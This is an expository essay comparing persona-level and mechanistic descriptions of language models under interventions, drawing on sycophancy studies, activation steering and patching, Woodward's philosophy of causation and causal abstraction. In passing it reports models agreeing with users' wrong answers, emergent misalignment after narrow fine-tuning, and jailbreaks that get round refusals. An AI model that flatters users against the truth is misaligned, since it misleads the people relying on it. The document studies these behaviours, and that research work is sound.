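# Whether persona-level or mechanistic descriptions better predict language model behaviour under interventions

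## Persona descriptions, mechanistic descriptions and interventions

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Persona-level descriptions of a model use terms for human character, such as sycophantic, careless or cautious. Mechanistic descriptions identify quantities inside the network and trace how they produce the output. The two kinds of description often lead to the same predictions about a model's behaviour when there is no intervention. Their predictions can differ when someone rewrites the prompt, trains the model further, lets a conversation run for hours or alters the numbers inside the network as it works. Which description is more reliable in those cases is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the kind of intervention.

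### How language models work

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Developers first train a base model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it computes) to improve its predictions. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to track what each character knows and wants.

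A base model only continues documents. To make it act as an assistant, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model write the Assistant's lines. In post-training, they adjust the weights to make those lines more helpful and accurate. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. It often begins with a system prompt, where the operator sets a role or rules.

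Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on a dataset of their choice. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) does this with fewer computing resources. It keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the network computes with W + BA. For a square matrix 5,120 numbers wide, an adapter of rank 8 trains 81,920 numbers instead of about 26 million.

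Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for working on model internals, lay out the standard picture of what happens inside. Each token starts as a list of several thousand numbers and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward block, which consists of neurons, transforms each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running total, the residual stream:

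x(next layer) = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x))

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for each prompt using its weights, which stay the same across prompts. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can remove or replace a single contribution and let the rest of the network run. Most experiments on internal mechanisms rely on this.

### Three kinds of description

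The simplest description of a model is a behavioural regularity, meaning a measured rate or score with no account of why it holds. Examples include "This model agrees with users' wrong answers 60% of the time" and a confidence score. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) computes a confidence score as the average log probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, and uses it to predict whether the answer is right.

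Some regularities involve personas without describing the model's character. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask a model the same question twice, changing one attribute of the person it must answer as, such as tolerance for risk. They measure how much the log odds of answer A over answer B shift. Their simplest prediction, which is a useful baseline, is that training changes a shift of x to gx, with the same multiplier g for every attribute.

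A persona-level description accounts for the model in terms of traits, beliefs, goals or a character it enacts. It ascribes dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. A persona here is a pattern of behaviour that recurs across tasks and that a short character description sums up. Someone who calls a model sycophantic because it agrees with wrong answers also predicts that it will overpraise a bad poem. If it does not, the label adds nothing to a measurement of how often the model agrees with wrong answers. Marks and colleagues give one reason to expect behaviour to recur across tasks. Under their persona selection model, post-training picks and refines a single character among the many that the base model learned from text.

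A mechanistic description names internal variables, where they sit in the network and how they cause the output. The meaning of "mechanistic" has changed over time, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses, the broadest of which covers all interpretability research. The narrow technical sense requires a causal claim about intermediate representations, so it excludes tests that look only at inputs and outputs, as well as findings that merely correlate an activation with an output. Millière and Buckner (2024) warn in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* that a complete account of the network as a long series of matrix multiplications would be true but would explain nothing about why the network gave a particular answer.

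Many published baselines belong to the first kind, so it helps to keep that kind separate when reading this literature. Huang and colleagues compare predictors built on causal variables against confidence scores and against classifiers that use activations without any knowledge of the mechanism. None of these baselines ascribes a trait or a belief to the model. A mechanistic predictor that outperforms them therefore predicts better than a regularity does, but whether it would outperform a good character description is still unknown.

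The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable parts. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) described the team's shift towards safety work that would produce results sooner and towards characterising models at different levels of abstraction.

### Tools for reading and editing activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. Its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond does nothing with it. A probe on its own therefore identifies only another regularity, though one inside the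 network.

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once. Researchers turned to it because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to read. In 2026, researchers disputed whether learned features are the right units. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in one open model have one main job. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons per token, from about 14,000 to 286,000 across one family. The second result concerns how compact a neuron-level description can be and leaves open what each neuron means. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steer behaviour about as well as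 trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers, so the best unit may depend on the task.

A trait direction is a direction in activation space associated with a trait or role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed one in *The Assistant Axis*. For each of 275 roles, they had a model answer 240 questions under five system prompts, which gives 1,200 answers per role. They discarded answers that did not express the role and averaged the activations over the rest. They then subtracted the average of the roles from the average for the model's ordinary behaviour. The resulting direction tracks how far the model is acting as its default Assistant. Such a direction is named in persona-level terms but measured as a quantity in the network. It belongs in a mechanistic description only when someone shows that changing it changes behaviour.

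Steering is the usual way to show that. It adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, turning h into h + αv, where α sets the strength. When Lu and colleagues steered models slightly away from the Assistant end, the models became more likely to fully adopt another identity. With stronger steering, they often became mystical or theatrical. Ablation switches off a component, such as an attention head, or subtracts the part of the activations that lies along a direction. Patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another.

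All of these edits can break a model in ways unrelated to what is being tested, so they need controls. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed a few directions associated with a reckless speaker during fine-tuning, then repeated the run, removing the same number of random directions instead. Only a difference between the two runs is evidence about recklessness.

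### Four kinds of change

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) treats prompting and editing internals as causal interventions at different levels of the same system, so it is reasonable to judge persona-level and mechanistic descriptions by a common standard. Philosophers call a relationship invariant if it holds across a stated range of interventions, and the theory of causal abstraction gives precise conditions under which a simple causal model can stand in for a detailed one. In practice, what counts as a correct prediction depends on the kind of intervention.

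With **a changed prompt**, the prediction should give the direction and rough size of the change on questions not used to form the description. Zhou and colleagues fit their multipliers on 181 questions and test them on 45 newly written ones. The prediction should also identify changes that affect the model's answers when they shouldn't. Huang and colleagues ask a model whether a price falls within a range, then replace the dollar sign with a lira sign. The correct answer stays the same, but such changes lower accuracy, and a good predictor identifies which answers become wrong.

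A prediction about **fine-tuning** must be made before the training run, from the dataset and the original model. It must name some behaviours outside the dataset that will change and some that will not. The hard cases are those like emergent misalignment, where a model trained on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

**A longer or unusual context** changes the model's input but not its weights. A useful prediction specifies which kinds of conversation shift the model, and in which direction. Lu and colleagues found that coding and how-to questions kept models close to the default Assistant, whereas emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own workings moved them away from it. The prediction must also specify whether it concerns the model's statements or its actions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language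 Models* (2025), models sometimes changed their stated beliefs without fully acting on them, and sometimes changed their actions without revising their stated beliefs.

A prediction about an edit to activations should cover which behaviour changes, how the change grows with the strength of the edit, and which abilities the model keeps. A persona-level description can't predict any of this by itself, because it doesn't refer to activations. Someone first has to link the trait to a direction in activation space, and the result then depends on how well that direction captures the trait.

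### An invented example and its real counterpart

Suppose that a model answers "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" when the user adds "I think it's Sydney". One observer concludes that the model is sycophantic. Another concludes that an internal variable representing the user's stated opinion drives the answer. Both explanations fit everything seen so far. They disagree about whether the answer depends on what would please the user or on what the user has stated, and a few edits to the prompt can make those two things differ.

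| Change to the prompt | "It is sycophantic" | "A variable carrying the user's stated opinion drives the answer" |
|---|---|---|
| The opinion is gone, but the user hopes aloud for a city with a beach | Still leans towards Sydney | Canberra |
| "I think it's the city with the Opera House" | Sydney | Sydney if the variable holds the meaning, Canberra if it holds only the name |
| "My brother thinks it's Sydney, and I've bet against him" | Canberra | Canberra if the variable registers whose opinion it is, Sydney if it holds any answer someone proposes |

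The predictions in the right-hand column are conditional because a one-line description of a mechanism doesn't specify what the variable represents. Until that is known, the description predicts less than it seems to. The predictions in the middle column seem firmer only because people know how human flatterers behave, and a model may behave differently. Measuring the rate of agreement doesn't show which prediction is correct in any of the three rows.

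In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models of roughly seven billion parameters multiple-choice questions along with a wrong opinion from the user. The models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average. Patching activations from a run without the opinion into a run with it reduced agreement in one Llama model by 36%. But they patched at layer 32, the model's last, which copies over something close to a finished answer and so reveals little about how the opinion changes the model's answer.

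Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked further upstream. They kept only science questions that a model got right alone and wrong once the user had named a wrong option. Then they patched one layer at a time and measured how much of the original answer's lead came back, on a scale where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

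recovery = (lead after patching − lead with opinion) / (lead without opinion − lead with opinion)

In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery began around layer 12, although the model did not settle on an answer until layer 17. The opinion is therefore present before the answer is settled and biases the later computation. It is carried by a small set of early attention heads, and ablating them removed most of the agreement while barely changing accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models tested, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

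When the user described the wrong option using none of the words in its text, eight of the ten most influential heads were the same as before. This answers the question in the second row of the table, at least for models of this size. The variable holds something closer to the option's meaning than to its letter or wording.

The models could also abandon a correct answer when the user suggested no alternative and wrote only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Someone relying on the stated-opinion variable would have predicted no change, so the word "sycophantic" does better here. But it doesn't reveal that the mechanism differs between the two cases. Chen and colleagues found that only four of the top ten heads overlapped with those for stated opinions, and several of the new ones encoded the model's own correct answer, apparently to suppress it. A developer who ablated the opinion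 heads therefore couldn't assume that "Are you sure?" would lose its effect too.

For the third row, Wang and colleagues compared prompts in which the user claims expertise and states a belief with prompts that attribute the same expertise and belief to a third person ("A professor of computer science... and they believe..."). Agreement was 13.6% higher on average in the first person. Relative to the overall level of agreement, this looks like a partial effect of whose opinion it is, smaller than a variable reserved for the user's own view would produce. The test doesn't cleanly separate the two views, because a user who quotes a professor may well share the professor's view, and none of the prompts has the user betting against it.

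Two further details of the study are evidence against the character reading. Agreement changed by no more than 4.4% in any model when the user posed as an expert rather than a beginner, though a human flatterer would surely treat the two differently. Also, at least two of the seven models, OPT and Pythia, are base models, so an Assistant character shaped by post-training cannot explain why they agree.

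## When a description holds under intervention

The word "sycophantic" covers both giving in to a user who names a wrong answer and giving in to one who only asks "Are you sure?", but Chen and colleagues traced these habits to partly different attention heads. That could make the word a poor description or a usefully general one, depending on what a description is for. In the philosopher James Woodward's widely used account, explaining a system's behaviour means showing how it would change under interventions, and an explanation is deeper if it holds under a wider range of them. His criteria apply to both traits and attention heads, so they allow a fair comparison between the two.

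### What counts as an intervention

Barometer readings fall before storms because low air pressure causes both. Anyone who watches the dial can predict the weather from it, but, as Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, points out, nobody can start or stop a storm by fiddling with the dial. Interventions separate causes from mere signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions that a change I must meet to count as an intervention on X, when the question is whether X affects Y:

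- I alone fixes the value of X, which no longer depends on its usual causes.
- I affects Y only through X, if at all.
- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves every other cause of Y as it was, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

A placebo effect violates the second condition. If patients recover because a doctor gave them a pill, whatever it contained, then handing out pills affects recovery through something other than the drug.

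An edit meant to change one trait of a language model can easily change something else instead. Suppose someone adds "You are a cautious assistant" to a system prompt to find out whether caution reduces risky advice. Risky advice may become rarer because the trait has changed, or because the word "cautious" makes refusals a more likely continuation and changes little else. Every prompt edit intervenes on the text, which the experimenter controls completely, but that does not show that it also intervenes on a trait. This is even harder to establish for fine-tuning, because one training run adjusts many weights at once.

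The effect of changing X from x′ to x is a difference between two outcomes:

effect = Y(X set to x, in circumstances B) − Y(X set to x′, in circumstances B)

The formula includes B because the same change in X can have different effects in different circumstances, unless the causes' effects are additive.

A pair of equations from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why a good fit to observations doesn't settle what an intervention will do. Let U and V stand for outside influences:

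Y = aX + U
Z = bX + cY + V

Substituting the first line into the second gives Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. Take a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, so that d = 7. Both equations for Z imply that raising X by one raises Z by 7, and they fit the same observations equally well. But if someone raises Y by one from outside and leaves X alone, the equation that includes Y implies that Z rises by 3, while the equation without Y implies no change.

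X could stand for how firmly a user states an opinion, Y for an internal variable that carries the opinion, and Z for the model's tendency to agree. The shorter equation then correctly predicts the effect of rewriting the prompt but wrongly predicts the effect of patching Y. The same is true of a purely behavioural account of sycophancy.

### Invariance and its range

For Woodward, an explanation answers questions of the form "what if things had been different?" A textbook derivation of the electric field around a charged wire shows how the field would change if the charge were larger, the distance greater or the wire bent into a circle. It also shows that some changes, such as using iron instead of copper, would make no difference. To answer such questions, a generalisation must be invariant, meaning that it still holds when someone intervenes on the conditions it mentions. "All the coins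 in my pocket are dimes" isn't invariant, even though it holds whatever the weather, because putting a penny in the pocket doesn't turn it into a dime.

Invariance comes in degrees and always has a range. An equation that relates a plant's height to water and fertiliser may hold for modest changes in either but fail if someone floods the plant or heats it to 1,000°C. Within its range, the equation still explains the plant's height, even if nobody can say exactly where the range ends. Woodward sees only a difference of degree between this equation and Coulomb's law, which also breaks down at very small distances.

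He also distinguishes invariance from breadth of application. A generalisation can describe many systems correctly and still fail when someone intervenes on any of them. For example, "Chat models agree with their users too much" might be true of dozens of models without helping a developer predict what would reduce the agreement in one.

A single successful edit doesn't establish an invariant relationship either. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and Garcez, 2021) describes a bank's machine learning system that turns down an applicant with an income of $32,000 but would have accepted them with $35,000. This is consistent with a system that ignores income until it reaches exactly $35,000, and with one that would accept an applicant who earns $34,000 and also enrols on an MBA. The applicant still doesn't know the equation that connects income to the decision. By the same reasoning,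 finding that one steering strength makes a model more polite reveals little about the effect of the next strength up.

Woodward offers no general measure for comparing two ranges of invariance, but when one range contains the other, the explanation with the wider range is better. Persona-level and mechanistic descriptions of language models may have ranges that overlap without either containing the other. For example, a trait label might hold across reworded prompts but fail under patching, while an account of certain attention heads might hold under patching but fail after fine-tuning. In that case neither description is better overall, and the choice depends on which intervention someone plans to make.

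### Criteria for choosing a level

Woodward later asked how to choose between causal claims that are all true but describe a system at different levels of detail. *Causation in biology* (Woodward, 2010) discusses three criteria, and *Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) adds a fourth.

A causal relationship is stable to the extent that it holds when background conditions change. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* uses the example of a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. Genes for dark skin lead to illiteracy in that society, but they would no longer do so if it stopped denying these people schooling. A steering result that holds under one system prompt but not another is unstable in the same way.

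A cause is more specific the more finely it controls its effect and the closer the relationship is to one cause having one effect. A radio's tuning dial is more specific than its power switch, since each position of the dial selects a different station. Ablating a component that a model needs for grammar would probably also stop its flattery, but, like the power switch, it would be an unspecific cause because it would disrupt the model's other output too.

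Proportionality means including the right amount of detail. In the standard example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red pecks at a scarlet one. "The scarlet colour caused the pecking" is true on Woodward's account, because changing the target to blue would have prevented it. But it leaves out that a crimson target would also have caused the pecking. "The red colour caused the pecking" includes that information, so it is the better explanation. Woodward's rule is to prefer, other things being equal, the claim that more fully represents what the effect depends on. "The model agreed because the user wrote the letter B" may be too specific in the same way, if any statement of the same opinion would have had the same effect.

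Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argued that criteria such as proportionality push explanations either too low or so high that they become nearly empty. In one of her cases, a pigeon pecks at a red target but will also peck if its chin is tickled or its cerebellum is electrically stimulated. If fuller coverage is better, the best explanation would seem to be "a red target, or tickling, or stimulation", treated as a single cause. Woodward replies that these are three variables, because an experimenter can set each without changing the others. A blindfold would block the effect of the target but not the effect of tickling. Someone who merges the variables can't represent what the blindfold does, and so can answer fewer questions.

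If ablating the attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion leaves the model just as likely to change its answer when asked "Are you sure?", then the label "sycophantic" covers causes that a developer can disrupt separately. The label could still be a good summary for someone who only changes prompts.

Conditional irrelevance is the most useful of the four criteria for comparing levels. The low-level variables that make up a high-level variable X are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome E if changing them can change E, but once an intervention holds X at a fixed value, any further change to them that is compatible with that value makes no difference to E. Temperature comes close to meeting this condition for the large-scale behaviour of a gas, because once the temperature and other large-scale quantities are fixed, almost any arrangement of the molecules gives the same result.

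This is also Woodward's answer to the objection that the most detailed description is always best because it covers more possibilities. He quotes the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who remark that nobody needs to model quarks to model a bulldozer. That is a fact about nature, and they call the alternative "model chaos". Woodward adds that an explanation can answer questions only if someone can actually produce it. A derivation of share prices from fundamental physics may exist in principle, but no one can use it to learn what would change those prices.

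He concludes that a high-level explanation is no worse than a detailed one when conditional irrelevance holds, but that some of the detail belongs in the explanation when it fails. He expects it to fail often in psychology, where facts about neurons probably matter even after all the psychological facts are fixed, and he recommends explanations that mix levels. The same may well be true of language models.

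### The case for mechanisms

Philosophers such as Machamer, Craver and Bechtel describe a mechanism as a set of parts and activities, organised so that together they produce some phenomenon. A description of a mechanism has to include what each part does and how the parts affect one another.

The practical argument for seeking mechanisms is that knowing them gives people more ways to intervene. Someone who knows only that a drug lowers blood pressure can change the dose, while someone who also knows which receptor it blocks can look for another drug that does the same, or predict which patients it won't help. Millière and Buckner make the same case for neural networks and compare the methods for studying them with those of neuroscience, where researchers silence one brain area or remove one gene at a time.

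Another argument is that the same behaviour can have different causes, which may produce different behaviour when conditions change. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3, an early language model, did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether a reader can track another person's false belief. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories that still required this reasoning, and performance fell substantially. Millière and Buckner argue that a test that works for children supports conclusions about them partly because psychologists know a good deal about how children solve it. That knowledge doesn't transfer to a network, and knowledge of human flatterers may not either.

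Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's internal activations at each layer. Many different explanations can be behaviourally faithful to the same model, and they may give different predictions when someone alters an intermediate step.

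### The case for higher levels

The opposing case begins with multiple realisation. A law of economics about money covers coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's computer, though they have nothing physical in common. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this example to argue that higher-level sciences have laws that physics could not usefully replace. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' three models all gave in to the user, though not through equally compact sets of heads, and a description of Llama's heads covers only Llama.

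Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a method of predicting behaviour at this higher level. The predictor treats a system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. People routinely predict one another this way without knowing anything about neurons. According to interpretationism, a system believes that it is raining if and only if the best overall interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief, whether or not anyone could find a separate internal item that stands for rain.

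Dennett's 1991 essay *Real Patterns* argues that beliefs are more than an observer's interpretation, because a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every detail. The description can be imperfect, so one observer might accept a simple pattern that fails one time in ten, another might prefer a more complicated one that fails less often, and neither would be mistaken.

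Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. One arrangement of five cells, known as a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who has noticed this can predict where the glider will be after four hundred steps without applying the rule.

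But the illustration also shows that an excellent high-level description can fail once someone edits the parts. A glider has a single cell at its tip, another just below and to one side, and a row of three at the base. If someone deletes the tip, the remaining cells settle into a stable ring of six. If someone instead deletes the middle of the row, everything dies within two steps. Both outcomes follow from the rule for single cells, but not from the description "it is a glider".

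Defenders of mechanisms can also argue that multiple realisation doesn't show that the details are irrelevant. As Woodward notes, it requires only that some different low-level states give the same high-level value. Conditional irrelevance requires that no low-level difference compatible with that value changes the outcome. Three models can all give in to the user through different attention heads and then respond quite differently to the same fine-tuning. A defender of the intentional stance also can't count success in ordinary conversation as success under intervention.

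Defenders of higher-level descriptions also have good replies. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that mechanisms are nested inside one another. A neuron's firing is a simple activity to someone studying a brain circuit, but a process involving ion channels to someone studying the neuron. No single level is the mechanistic one. A variable such as "the user's stated opinion" already ignores most of what happens in the network, so someone who relies on it also assumes that the rest doesn't matter. Researchers also usually need careful studies of behaviour to find out what a mechanism should explain.

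Interpretationists can accept tests under intervention without giving up their view. They hold that a belief is whatever the best interpretation attributes, so an interpretation that fails after a small change was not the best one. Researchers have begun to run roughly this kind of test on language models, checking whether a belief label drawn from one task predicts behaviour on others.

Both sides therefore need evidence on whether the details still matter once the high-level variable is fixed. If they do, an instruction to change that variable may not have a definite effect.

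### When "raise the trait" has no definite effect

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines give an invented example in which researchers believe that high total cholesterol causes heart disease. The researchers don't know that total cholesterol combines LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Each can be low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high.

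| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Suppose about 48% of a population has heart disease, and a doctor sets people's total cholesterol to medium. Their chance of disease becomes 10% if the treatment leaves HDL high and LDL low, but 80% if it does the reverse. Spirtes and Scheines, who give this example, call the treatment an ambiguous manipulation because fixing total cholesterol doesn't fix HDL and LDL, the quantities that affect the risk.

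Observational data would not reveal the problem. About 61% of people who already have medium cholesterol have heart disease, which is not the rate under either treatment. Even a randomised trial could mislead, because testing one drug would give a single rate, and nothing in the data would show that a different drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would have given another.

Suppose instead that the chance of heart disease is 0.1 when total cholesterol is low, 0.3 when it is medium, whatever the mix of HDL and LDL, and 0.8 when it is high. Setting the total to medium then has a determinate effect, a 0.3 chance of disease, however the doctor does it. Once the total is fixed, HDL and LDL are conditionally irrelevant to heart disease.

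The route may still matter for other outcomes. The example also includes another disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL, so the risk of that disease still depends on the route. Intervening on a high-level variable can therefore have a predictable effect on one outcome but not on another.

Trait scores have the same structure. Suppose a questionnaire gives a model a score T = u + v, where u and v are internal quantities that start at zero, and the rate of some unwanted behaviour is 0.1 + 0.3u. Raising T to 1 by increasing u alone raises the rate to 0.4, while doing so by increasing v alone leaves it at 0.1. If the rate is instead 0.1 + 0.3(u + v), it rises to 0.4 whichever combination of u and v brings T to 1.

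| How T goes from 0 to 1 | Rate if only u matters | Rate if the sum matters |
|---|---|---|
| u rises by 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| v rises by 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| u and v each rise by 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| u rises by 2, v falls by 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Raising the trait has no definite effect on the behaviour when only u matters. If the behaviour depends on the sum of u and v, the trait law holds for all four ways of raising the score and can be used without knowing about u and v.

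Ordinary testing might never distinguish the two cases. Suppose u and v rise and fall together in every model and prompt that anyone has tried, so that each is always half of T. If only u affects the rate, the rate equals 0.1 + 0.15T in all of these tests, and the trait score predicts it perfectly. The prediction fails once an intervention changes v alone. A new system prompt, a fine-tuning run and a steering vector could each raise the score through a different mixture of u and v, so correctly predicting the effect of one is weak evidence that the score will predict the effects of the others.

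Researchers can test a trait by producing the same change in its score in several ways and comparing the effects on behaviour. If the behaviour changes by the same amount each time, the trait can be treated as a causal variable. If it doesn't, they can look for the part of the trait that affects the behaviour and describe the model in terms of that part, much as doctors now measure LDL and HDL cholesterol separately.

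### Causal abstraction

Comparing a few routes is an informal test, which the theory of causal abstraction makes exact. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from a causal model, which is a set of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from other variables. A neural network is a causal model with an enormous number of variables, and a proposed explanation is usually a much smaller one.

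Call the network L, for low-level, and the explanation H, for high-level. To connect them, a researcher needs two translations. One, written τ, turns a complete state of the network into a state of the explanation. The other, written ω, turns each intervention i on the network into an intervention on the explanation. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention that ω covers,

τ(result of running L after i) = result of running H after ω(i)

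To say that a simple causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed one, such as a neural network, means that two procedures give the same answer. In the first, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the outcome into the simple model's terms. In the second, the researcher translates the intervention into those terms and then runs the simple model.

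Geiger and colleagues work through a small example of a circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. The high-level model has a variable B1 that is 1 when A1 and A2 match, a variable B2 that is 1 when A3 and A4 match, and an output C that is 1 when B1 and B2 are equal. The low-level model is a small neural network meant to compute the same function. It represents B1 with two hidden units rather than one. One unit computes A1 − A2 and the other computes A2 − A1, with negative results replaced by zero. These two units are equal only when the inputs match, so the researcher takes B1 to be 1 when the units are equal. A second pair of units likewise represents B2.

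The usual way to test such a proposal is an interchange intervention, which sets part of the network to the value it would have had on a different input. It is a form of patching, with a prediction attached. For this circuit it could go as follows:

1. Pick a base input, say 0, 0, 1, 0. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0.
2. Pick a source input, say 1, 0, 1, 1. Now B1 is 0, B2 is 1 and C is again 0.
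3. Run the network on the source input and record the two hidden units that stand for B1.
4. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite those two units with the recorded values.
5. Work out what the high-level model implies. B1 is now 0, from the source, and B2 is still 0, from the base. They are equal, so C should be 1.
6. Check the network's output against this prediction.

The network passes, and its output changes to 1. Both inputs gave 0 when run normally, so the overwritten units can't simply have carried over a finished answer. The last-layer patching in Wang and colleagues' study of sycophancy was open to that explanation, but a careful choice of base and source inputs avoids the problem.

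Researchers can't test every pair of inputs on a large model, so they test many pairs and count how often the prediction comes true. This success rate measures how well the high-level description holds for a stated set of inputs and interventions. Huang and colleagues use variables confirmed in this way to predict when a model will make mistakes.

The same test applies to a trait law. In the example with u and v, the high-level model is that T determines the rate of the behaviour. We start from a base run in which u and v are both zero, and overwrite both with their values from a source run in which T is 1. The trait law is an abstraction of this system if the rate depends on the sum of u and v, but not if it depends on u alone. If it depends on u alone, the rate becomes 0.4 for some sources and 0.1 for others, and no function of T can give both results.

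### What causal abstraction leaves open

The test depends on the translation, and the definition places few limits on which translations a researcher may use. This is an old problem in the philosophy of computation. Early theories held that a physical system runs a program if some mapping links the system's states to the program's states. Critics replied that if any mapping is allowed, almost any object runs almost any program. Requiring the mapping to respect causes and interventions rules out many of these cases, but it doesn't single out one mapping as correct.

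Geiger and colleagues show this with a second circuit. One component computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. Another component registers whether the first pair matches, but none registers whether the second pair does. A reversible relabelling of the circuit's states still turns it into the earlier circuit, including B2, but the corresponding interventions become less natural. Setting B2 to 1 in the relabelled version is equivalent to making one component copy another in the original. Whether the circuit "really" represents the second pair therefore depends on which interventions count as basic.

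One network can also support several correct abstractions. For example, a model that includes only the four inputs and the output correctly predicts the effect of every change of input, but it doesn't cover edits to hidden units. Similarly, a persona-level description and a mechanistic one could both hold, each for its own set of interventions. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about sparse autoencoders, which find more or fewer features in the same activations depending on the researcher's settings. Some researchers take this as a sign that the true features have not yet been found. It could equally mean that no single division of the network is the right one, and that a division is good if it helps with the prediction or edit in question.

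Interchange interventions also cover a limited range, because they use only values that the network produces on real inputs. Strong steering can push activations to values that no input would produce, and a description that passed every interchange test might still fail there. Geiger and colleagues argue that such questions are best approached through generalisation and prediction, which in practice means fixing the translation on one set of cases and then trying it on others.

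### Questions to put to a description

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions their claim covers, and which rival hypotheses their evidence can't rule out. In their example, an edit to a layer changes how often a model refuses requests. This shows that intervening in that layer works under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that anyone has found the refusal mechanism, or that the edit will stop a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). Together with Woodward's criteria, these requirements suggest four questions to ask of any description, whether persona-level or mechanistic.

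Whether a description holds under intervention depends partly on which variable the intervention changes. A claim about "sycophancy" could concern a questionnaire score, a rate of agreement or a position along a trait direction. These may move together until someone intervenes on one of them. A variable may not match the trait even if it is named after the trait and correlates highly with it in ordinary use.

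Telling a model to be blunt, fine-tuning it on blunt answers and adding a "bluntness" direction to its activations may all raise the same bluntness score. If the model later behaves differently depending on which method was used, the score isn't enough to predict its behaviour. An intervention may also affect behaviour through some path other than the trait, so this is worth checking.

A description may hold only over a limited range. Strong steering changed Lu and colleagues' models differently from mild steering, and a straight line fitted to the mild results would not have predicted the difference. The kind of question asked also matters, since a relationship fitted on trivia may not hold for medical advice.

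Whether a description holds under intervention can depend on background conditions, because the system prompt, the language and everything said earlier in a conversation can all change the effect of the same edit. For a mechanistic description, these conditions also include the model's weights. After fine-tuning, the attention heads that used to carry information about the user's opinion may carry something else.

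## Whether trait and belief labels predict behaviour on other tasks

Researchers must first decide that a model is "cautious" before they can test whether that label holds under intervention. They can give the model a personality questionnaire, ask a person or another model to rate its conversations, or record what it does in tasks. These methods often produce scores with the same name, but the scores often differ for the same model, so it matters which method a study used.

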